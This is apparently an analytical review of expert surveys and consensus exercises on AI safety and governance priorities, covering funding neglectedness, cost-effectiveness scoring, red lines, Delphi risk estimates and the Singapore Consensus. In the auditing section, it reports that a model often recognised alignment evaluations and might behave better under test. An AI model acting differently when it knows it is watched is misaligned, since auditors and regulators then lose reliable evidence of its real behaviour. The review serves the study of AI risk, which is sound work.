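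An approach is neglected when few people work on it or it receives little money, however promising it is. Philanthropists often consider neglectedness alongside importance and tractability, because they expect the first researchers in a field to find more than the five-hundredth. The promise score of O'Brien and colleagues includes only importance and tractability. They still describe dangerous capability evaluations as undercapitalized, because 5 of the 31 respondents who prioritized such approaches wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. They did not measure how much money the field already received.

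Staff counts give a rough idea of how neglected a research area is. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research, a consultancy, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by repeatedly improving its outputs. Most major AI companies have teams doing this work, partly because it makes their products more useful.

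*The AI infrastructure security shortlist* estimates that about 120 people with existential risk in mind had significantly advanced work to protect the computer systems that run advanced AI. That is equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. On these figures, iterative alignment has roughly ten times as many staff.

One simple assumption is that each new researcher adds value in proportion to the percentage by which they enlarge the field. One more person enlarges a field of 50 by 2% and a field of 500 by 0.2%, so if the two fields were equally important, they would do ten times as much good in the smaller one.

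The real difference could be much larger or smaller because the two estimates use different definitions. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry in its review and did not cover security. A field may also be small because its problems are very hard. The respondents who gave access control a tractability score of 2.75 evidently doubted that a modest grant would achieve much, no matter how few people worked on it.

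The figures show that an approach can be unpopular without being neglected. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a training method in which one model's judgements help shape another's behaviour, ranked only 69th by promise, but large teams at AI companies do this kind of work. Arb Research lists AE Studio's programme as a search for overlooked ideas that engineers can test by experiment. If that description is right, the low ratings for theory in 2024 are weak evidence of the programme's current value.

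### Counting work that already exists

*AI Security Priorities*, which the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND published with other specialists in July 2026, includes neglectedness in its formula. The exercise covered 68 possible projects, some technical and others for governments. Besides collecting the workshop's importance ratings, half of them from people in industry, and the other experts' ratings of effort, the team had two researchers search for existing work of a substantial size. It then calculated:

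cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose a project has an importance of 40 and an effort of 10. If nobody is working on it, its cost-effectiveness is 40/(10 × 1) = 4. One existing effort reduces the score to 2, and nine reduce it to 0.4. The formula counts every existing effort equally, so a small team lowers the score as much as a large government programme does. The team acknowledges that the formula also can't account for confidential work inside companies and governments.

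| Project | Average importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| US strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats for AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Protocols for auditing security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
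| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for expert red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Guidance on responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The first five projects in the table had the highest importance scores, and the last five had the highest cost-effectiveness scores. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective projects are basic tools the field still lacks, while the most important ones often need governments or difficult research. One example is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data even while the model is running. Specialists gave it the fourth-highest importance score, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.02. In the earlier survey, O'Brien and colleagues' respondents similarly rated it 4.57 for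 importance and 3.43 for tractability.

The order within each group depends heavily on how the team converted the ratings. Workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5. The team converted these ratings to -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the descriptions in the scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4.

This conversion put the resource hub first for cost-effectiveness. The published average and standard deviation are possible only if 12 people rated the hub and exactly one gave it a 5. That person's answer contributed 100 of the 105 total points, for an average of 105/12 = 8.75. If that person had answered 4, the average would have been 15/12 = 1.25, cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 2.29 to about 0.33, and the hub would have fallen out of the top ten. On the original scale, the hub's average importance was 2.75, slightly below the midpoint.

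The top of the importance ranking is also uncertain. Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy, and four of them gave it a 5. If one more person had rated it 5 instead of 4, its average would have risen by 10 points, and only 0.89 points separate first place from third. The team warns that its small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

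The published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities also leaves out security audits, which had the second-highest score. The team left them out because they were already on its list of the most important priorities, and it wanted the two lists to cover 18 different subjects. A funder who read only the cost-effectiveness list would therefore miss them.

Irregular sells audits and red teaming to AI companies and governments, so it could profit if funders followed these recommendations. The paper discloses this and says Irregular's staff helped design the method. Independent reviewers received the disclosure before reading the paper, and RAND asked them to check whether the scoring could favour the authors' interests. Outside experts rated importance and effort, which limits the company's influence over the results, but the organisers chose how to convert those ratings into scores.

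## Which goals do AI governance professionals favour?

In late 2022, Rethink Priorities ran the survey that asked AI governance professionals most directly about their goals. The results are not openly published, but Rethink Priorities shares them under a policy on how readers may pass them on. Two later polls have public results, one of civil society organisations and one of people with experience in American national security. Both groups favoured "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that should be banned outright.

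A popular goal may not reduce risk. Its effect depends on what happens after someone achieves it, and people who favour the same goal may expect different outcomes.

### From a goal to lower risk

Rethink Priorities told respondents that an intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. One of its examples, from global health, was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In AI governance, an intermediate goal might be enabling third parties to test frontier models. A theory of change explains how reaching such a goal would lead to the outcome people want.

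A theory of victory is a plan for the whole problem. Convergence Analysis, a research group, divides it into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should keep the risk of existential catastrophe negligible for hundreds or thousands of years and leave humanity free to choose its future. The strategy should be plausible and specify what people should do, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't count.

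Two different strategies can have the same goal. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both wanted to put nuclear weapons under a world authority. Einstein hoped that nations would agree to create one, while Russell proposed that the United States impose it, by war if necessary, while it was still the only country that had the weapons.

Convergence Analysis describes three theories of victory for AI. The first is an international ban on development beyond a set threshold. The second is a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to enforce safety. The third is "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up defensive uses of AI so that they stay ahead of attacks. The group doesn't choose between them, and suggests that people who are also undecided might prefer work that helps several, such as raising public awareness of the risks.

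Third-party testing could also be useful under all three, but only if several other things go right. In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, the organisation, which tests models as an outside auditor, gives the main aim of auditing as to "identify and therefore reduce risks from AI". The "therefore" covers at least five steps:

1. Outsiders get enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the practice as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and includes models that a company uses only internally. This step fails if the developer only lets auditors send prompts to the finished product.
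2. The tests reveal what the model would do in real use. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often knew when it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.
3. Someone turns the finding into a decision. In Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), *AI and the Future of National Security*, respondents commented that no framework exists for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system.
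4. The developer obeys the decision. It may instead release the model anyway if the penalty is smaller than the cost of delay.
5. Total risk falls. It might not, if a less careful developer releases a similar model a month later.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the chance of a decision is only 20% because nobody has the authority to act on a finding, this falls to 8%. Perfect access for auditors would then raise it only to 10%, while a way of making decisions that works 80% of the time would bring it back to 33%. A funder of third-party testing might therefore do more good by paying for work on decision rules than for more tests.

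The chain can also do harm. A model that recognised the test and behaved well could get a clean report, which might lead a regulator to be less vigilant.

### The funder that did not know what to fund

A possibility like this makes it hard to tell whether achieving a goal would be good at all. Open Philanthropy faced this problem in its AI governance grantmaking, which Muehlhauser led. He wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

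One of his examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. The effect of faster AI progress was just as unclear. The resulting economic growth might make politics more cooperative, but there would be less time to develop safeguards.

Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. In his example without sign uncertainty, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units (30 − 10), at $50,000 each. Such a grant could easily fall below a funder's minimum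 standard, even though it is three times as likely to help as to harm.

Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it considered beneficial, because its expectations kept changing. It mostly funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people entering the field, and advice for governments and companies. It also backed a few goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for becoming highly confident in advanced AI systems.

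### What Rethink Priorities asked

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey on the subject. Max Räuker and Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities sent 229 invitations and received 107 replies. Rethink Priorities called limited "strategic clarity" a key bottleneck for the field, citing Muehlhauser's writing.

The questionnaire covered five subjects:

- the respondent's theory of victory
- how the respondent would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals
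- other goals the respondent would suggest
- how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was
- when transformative AI would arrive

Asking about 53 goals and a theory of victory together was a good idea because an analyst could, in principle, check whether supporters of the same goal had the same plan in mind, or whether people who disagreed about a goal also disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

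The public pages describe this design but give no results. At first, readers had to request access to a folder containing the summary. When someone asked why the announcement left out the findings, an author referred them to an explanation in the report and said the team had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the team's view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had apparently reached the limit on individual invitations. The team still expects readers to follow the sharing policy.

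The restrictions make the survey more useful as a guide for insiders than as public evidence. A funder can read the results and act on them, but a critic who publicly disputes the funder's reading must follow the policy. Outsiders are also less likely to find errors like those in the published numbers of other surveys. No one can cite the open pages as evidence that governance professionals favour a particular goal. Even if all 107 respondents had supported the same goal, they would have been less than half of those invited.

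The survey also predates ChatGPT and the political openings that followed. A co-author regretted this in a Rethink Priorities discussion and expected new readers to notice "odd omissions". The co-author still considered the survey a good second-level introduction to AI strategy, and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists.

### Can polling produce a strategy?

Some critics think surveys are the wrong way to choose intermediate goals. They think a strategist should start from the desired end, such as surviving the arrival of very powerful AI, and work backwards to what has to happen first. The strategist should then look for barriers, invite others to criticise the plan and find out what options exist. The best goal may be one nobody has thought of, so respondents can't choose it. And if specialists don't know whether regulation helps, they won't find out by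 averaging 107 uncertain opinions.

A defender of the survey can reply that it had more modest aims. Rethink Priorities wanted to broaden the range of options people consider and to guide further work on judging them. Seeing where specialists disagree shows where careful reasoning is most needed. Specialists can also learn that others share a view they had thought unusual, which makes it easier to coordinate. Respondents could propose new goals, so they weren't entirely limited to the original list.

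The critics are right that a poll can't show whether a chain of steps will work, but people who reason backwards from a goal also rely on judgement. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues set out nine broad plans for dealing with powerful AI and rated each plan's feasibility and its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The ratings come from four people at one think tank, who call them subjective.

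Their method is still informative because it shows what each recommendation depends on. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine plans. A larger American lead over China is less valuable under plans that try to preserve an international balance of power. Two people could therefore disagree about the American lead because they disagree about how much AI will transform geopolitics, and more research on that question might resolve their disagreement. The cybersecurity conclusion matches the 2023 survey, in which almost everyone who rated protection against espionage supported it.

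Michael Dickens's three-month review of the field is another alternative to a poll. Rethink Priorities commissioned it but doesn't necessarily share its views. Dickens reasoned that safety research reduces risk only if companies and governments adopt its results, and that few people work on persuading them. He cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Two of his four favourite projects were talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing legislation to reduce it, and the other two concerned animal welfare. He wrote that a proposal should ideally have a causal arrow from "this regulation gets passed" to "we survive".

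Dickens acknowledged that he spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis, had no background in policy, and assumed that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, includes quick estimates that work on implementation gets less than 10% as much funding as research. But Dickens wrote that he had not seriously tried to compare how much work goes into research and advocacy. His argument shows how advocacy might be the missing step, but a funder would need better figures before moving much money.

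### What later polls favoured

*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking exercise held with civil society groups in February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris. At a workshop, 61 people proposed ways to fill gaps in governance. The organisers condensed these proposals into 15 priorities and then 10, which 44 organisations ranked. An organisation's first choice got 10 points, its second 9, and so on.

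| Priority | Average points |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
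| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

Audits came second in this forced choice and were the most frequent pick in Uuk and colleagues' top-ten exercise, so support for them held up both times respondents had to choose. However, the 2025 item combined audits with penalties, and some organisations may have cared more about the penalties.

A high average score doesn't establish consensus, though Jeanmaire and colleagues interpret it that way. Red lines could score 7.25 if every organisation ranked them third or fourth, or if half ranked them first and the rest sixth or seventh. A low score could come from low rankings or from missing ones, because some organisations must have left items unranked. If every organisation had ranked all ten items, the averages would add up to 55, but they add up to 48.82. The survey also went out through professional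 networks, so there is no response rate.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

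Respondents could endorse as many red lines as they wished. Nearly all (96%) agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to stop AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Fewer supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%) or a red line on AI in mass surveillance (52%). Most (61%) thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons.

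These practitioners' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Dickens argues that research is most useful when there is plenty of time, so people who expect powerful AI within a few years have more reason to prefer advocacy.

The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet only 26% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 at 10% or more. Many of them evidently thought that AI could escape human control without causing a disaster on that scale, or took "outside human control" to mean something milder, such as people gradually handing decisions over to machines.

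The survey's foreword also overstates one result when it reports that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, which is about 34 people, or under a third of the sample. Another 24% of respondents were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

Experts can favour an agreement without expecting one. Brandt and Segal report on a survey of 350 foreign policy experts, in which more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035 and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, people who favour binding international rules may benefit from drafting them now, so that governments have them ready to adopt after an accident.

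### Have the favoured goals changed?

Published polls can't show whether governance professionals have changed their minds since 2022, because the 2022 results aren't openly available and the later polls put different questions to different groups. Red lines were prominent in both 2025 and 2026, which could reflect a shift in opinion, but the organisers also chose to ask about them.

The evidence of change is better for the funder, Open Philanthropy. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* described its 2025 priorities, which were far more specific than those of 2020. Open Philanthropy now funded work to make AI capabilities and risks more visible, including tests for dangerous capabilities and research on how much access auditors need. It also supported technical and policy safeguards, and training for people and institutions. Berger and Oehlsen saw value in policy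 work that included proposals to require safety practices from large developers, such as California's SB 53. In 2020, Muehlhauser had been unsure whether tighter regulation would help or harm.

Berger and Oehlsen still saw substantial disagreement among experts about how policies would affect AI's risks and benefits, so they continued to fund people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy and with each other. For example, two groups that Open Philanthropy had funded reached opposing conclusions about whether language models make biological attacks easier.

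## What do repeated rounds and negotiated consensus add?

In a Delphi study, experts explain their answers, read other people's reasons and can change their minds, which respondents to a one-off questionnaire can't do. Saeri and colleagues used this method in late 2025 with 272 experts. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. But "catastrophe" covered very different amounts of harm, and the experts disagreed widely.

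Experts can also negotiate a shared text, as more than 100 people did in Singapore in 2025. The result shows which research agenda people from rival companies and countries could agree on, but not how many had doubts or what they would fund first.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, originally for forecasting. A typical study has five steps:

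1. The organisers recruit a panel of experts and send everyone the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, often with reasons.
3. The organisers send the panel a summary of the answers and reasons, without saying who gave them.
4. Each expert reads the summary and either keeps or revises their answer.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach a stopping point. They may fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when enough people agree, or stop when the answers no longer change much.

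Anonymity is supposed to prevent some of the problems of meetings, where junior people may defer to a famous professor and someone who has defended a position in front of colleagues may be reluctant to abandon it. In a Delphi study, participants don't know whose argument they are reading, and they can change their answers without embarrassment. Feedback can also clear up disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

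The standard objection to repeated rounds is that people may change their answers simply to conform to the group. Suppose five experts put the chance of an accident at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. After seeing the median of 10%, they revise their answers to 8%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 15%. The panel now looks much more certain, but its median hasn't changed. If the true chance is 50%, the expert who said 60% was the closest and has moved further from the right answer.

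Reviews of the method disagree about how serious this problem is. Fred Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) concluded that consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, conveyed to participants by the statistical summary. Gene Rowe and George Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) was more favourable. In 12 of the studies it reviewed, Delphi groups were more accurate than the pooled answers of people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in another two. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of consulting a group.

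Researchers can make such comparisons only when they know or later learn the right answer. Nobody can yet make them for forecasts of AI catastrophes by 2030.

### Three rounds in late 2025

Saeri and colleagues ran one round a month from September to November 2025. Experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years, in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

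The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied by risk. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm.

Between rounds, participants received charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. One summary, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, reported that "skepticism dominates" on whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough. Such wording could encourage conformity, because readers learn which view is more common as well as the arguments.

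The later questionnaires also came with each person's earlier answers filled in. This saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. An unchanged rating might mean that someone had considered the other arguments and rejected them, or that they had clicked past the question.

Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, and a panel can converge because dissenters leave. Suppose eight of ten experts rate a developer's responsibility 5 and two rate it 2. If those two drop out, the remaining eight agree, although nobody has changed their mind. The paper does not compare the answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

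It also gives no figures for how far ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much agreement existed from the start. The experts' comments do show that people responded to the feedback in different ways:

- One rated companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem, because other experts had made it clear that the harm arises at deployment.
- Another raised several ratings of vulnerability to overreliance on AI, despite the group's low ratings, because they thought the others were underestimating the danger.
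- A third continued to rate governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, and compared the majority's view to holding judges responsible for crimes.

The method is meant to produce changes like the first one. The other two comments show that some people resisted the majority, but a few selected quotations aren't enough to tell how common that was.

### Which risks came first

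The five risks with the highest average severity were almost tied. The table also gives the average chance of catastrophe in each scenario, with 95% confidence intervals for the business-as-usual scenario.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
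| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause harm through a malicious user, an accident or the AI system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result.

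Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The 24 include harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no category for such harm, and the team warns against reading much into those ratings.

Average severity ratings fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, when experts imagined pragmatic mitigations. This is weak evidence that the mitigations would work, because people who rate risks both with and without mitigations will naturally give lower numbers for the scenario with them. One expert noticed that their estimates had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much of this was a bias towards round numbers. The team also described the mitigations only briefly, and acknowledges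 that experts may have pictured different policies.

The severity ranking gives little extra weight to the worst outcomes. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm (scored 3) has the same mean severity as one with a 50% chance of negligible harm (1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe (5). But on the study's scale, substantial harm means 1 to 99 deaths, while catastrophe means more than a million. This may be why AI systems that pursue their own goals are missing from the top five, even though experts gave them about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information.

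The experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity. The team says all 272 experts saw the question, but the leading percentages match whole numbers of people only if 213 answered, roughly the number who finished the study.

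### Who should deal with the risks

The experts thought the people most exposed to AI risks were not the ones most responsible for reducing them. They generally rated AI users and affected members of the public 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but gave the affected public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same scores on most.

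Few participants were judging their own employers. Of the 227 who named their type of organisation, 9 worked at a frontier AI company and 12 in government.

The responsibility rating combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert could give a government a 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, and a developer a 5 because it can change the model. The ratings therefore show whom experts hold responsible, but not how to divide the work. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values. For example, Saeri and colleagues point out that whether a cloud computing provider should answer for what its customers' AI agents do is largely a question of values.

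The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority matched it exactly. (The main text sets that majority at more than 60%, the supplement at more than 50%.) For vulnerability, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 met this definition, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The team concludes that experts agree most at the extremes.

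Part of that difference is arithmetic. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts chose 5, so the second condition is nearly met. But if 25% of experts choose 2, 45% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, the median is 3 and the rating fails, even though everyone is within one point of the median.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's scale covered ten kinds of harm. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, left several countries without power or created a total surveillance state.

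A million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad only if each death counts as a loss of $100,000. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, about a hundred times as much. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost wages would reach the catastrophic level, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

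Some comments also suggest that experts were adding up many small losses. Comments on scams and cyberattacks refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and one expert argued that AI-enabled scams had already passed it. Someone who reasoned this way would consider catastrophe almost certain, while an expert who pictured a single disaster might consider it very unlikely, so an average of their answers would reflect neither view.

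An average can also be higher than most experts' estimates. If eight of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 50%, the average is 14%, even though most of them put it well below 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. Medians would show whether a typical expert also gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance.

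The headline on the study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The website explains that these outcomes include financial losses, but the paper presents the percentages more cautiously, as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

The team says its figures agree with those from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since 21.5% and 2.2% would count as agreeing. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

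Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and cite guidelines for American dams. The comparison with dams is persuasive if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less so if it is $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy.

### Do 18 risks of 10% make catastrophe likely?

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. Their study doesn't support calculating that chance by treating the risks as independent, because they expect the risks to be correlated. For 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that calculation would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

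The categories also overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and terrorists use the model to make a virus that kills two million people. Experts could count this single event under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If each of the four categories has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34% if the risks are independent, but only 10% if all four refer to the same event.

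Even without overlap, a shared cause can make catastrophes cluster. For example, there might be a 20% chance of a reckless AI race, with each risk having a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if the race happens and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. Each risk still averages 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%), but catastrophes now tend to happen in the same futures, so more futures have none.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
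|---|---|
| All are independent | 85% |
| A reckless race makes all of them likelier, as above | 49% |
| They form six independent groups of three, and each group happens together | 47% |
| All happen together or not at all | 10% |

With the study's own averages instead of a flat 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. It can't be lower than 21.5% because that is the chance of the most likely catastrophe. To narrow the range, a future study would have to ask experts directly how likely at least one AI catastrophe is, using a single definition of catastrophe.

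### The Singapore Consensus

Negotiation produces an agreed text instead of ratings. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries attended a conference in Singapore on research priorities for AI safety. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and members of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

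A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft for consultation. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chaired, and on more than a dozen existing lists of research priorities. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text several times. The final version covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, but not research on policy.

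As in a Delphi study, people commented on one version and then saw another. But they discussed the text in person, without the anonymity that protects people who disagree, and their comments led to new wording instead of new ratings.

The document's account of this process mentions no vote. Suppose 30 of 100 participants thought that research on mathematical guarantees of safety was a poor use of money. They might have objected until the drafters softened a sentence, or accepted the item because the document also covered their own field. Readers of the final text couldn't tell whether either had happened or all 100 had been satisfied. The list of contributors shows who took part, but not what each person thought of each item.

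A funder also can't learn from the document what to support first. It lists research on testing AI systems and on verifying that they meet a specification, but doesn't rank them. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, by contrast, specialists rated evaluations far more promising than provable safety.

A negotiated text can instead identify work that competitors might be willing to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. It suggests that AI companies and governments could cooperate similarly on risk thresholds and some evaluation methods. An anonymous survey could show that many individuals like this idea, but a conference also puts people from rival organisations in touch with each other.

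The 2026 Singapore Consensus followed a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" but does not quantify that agreement. It also lists the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas, including at least five unranked priorities for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks.

Comparing the two editions shows how the agenda has changed. In 2025, research on helping society withstand harm from AI was a subsection of the chapter on control. In 2026 it had its own chapter, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

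The organisers of such a conference could measure disagreement by asking participants to rate each item anonymously once the text was final. Saeri and colleagues suggest another useful step, a Delphi study of how well different safeguards work and how tractable they are. Experts in the study would see one another's objections to practices such as those in the 2023 survey and could revise their ratings.

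## How do specialists differ from general machine learning researchers?

AI safety specialists usually put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher than general machine learning researchers do. The median specialist's estimate is three times as high in one of the closer comparisons and five times as high in another. The groups differ less on what to do about the risk, although specialists are far more willing to slow AI development.

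The reason for the gap is less clear. Specialists know the arguments about catastrophic risk better, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to become specialists. None of the main surveys followed people as they entered the field.

### The chance of extreme outcomes

The standard figures on general researchers date from October 2023, because in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues.

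Two older surveys covered specialists. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) polled 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) covered a poll of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They included staff of OpenAI and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Bensinger worked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave estimates.

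The table pairs the questions that are most alike.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2021 (Bensinger) | The future's value is "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems don't do what "the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | About 40% | Quoted answers run from 2% to 96% |
| General researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 10% | 19.4% | Middle half spans 29 points |
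| Specialists, 2026 (summit) | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% | 34% | Middle half runs from 14% to 50% |
| General researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% | Middle half spans 20 points |

Neither pair matches exactly. Bensinger's question also covers a future that is pleasant but falls far short of what was possible. One respondent who answered 50% said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. The 2026 question doesn't mention AI, so some people may have included nuclear war or pandemics in their estimates.

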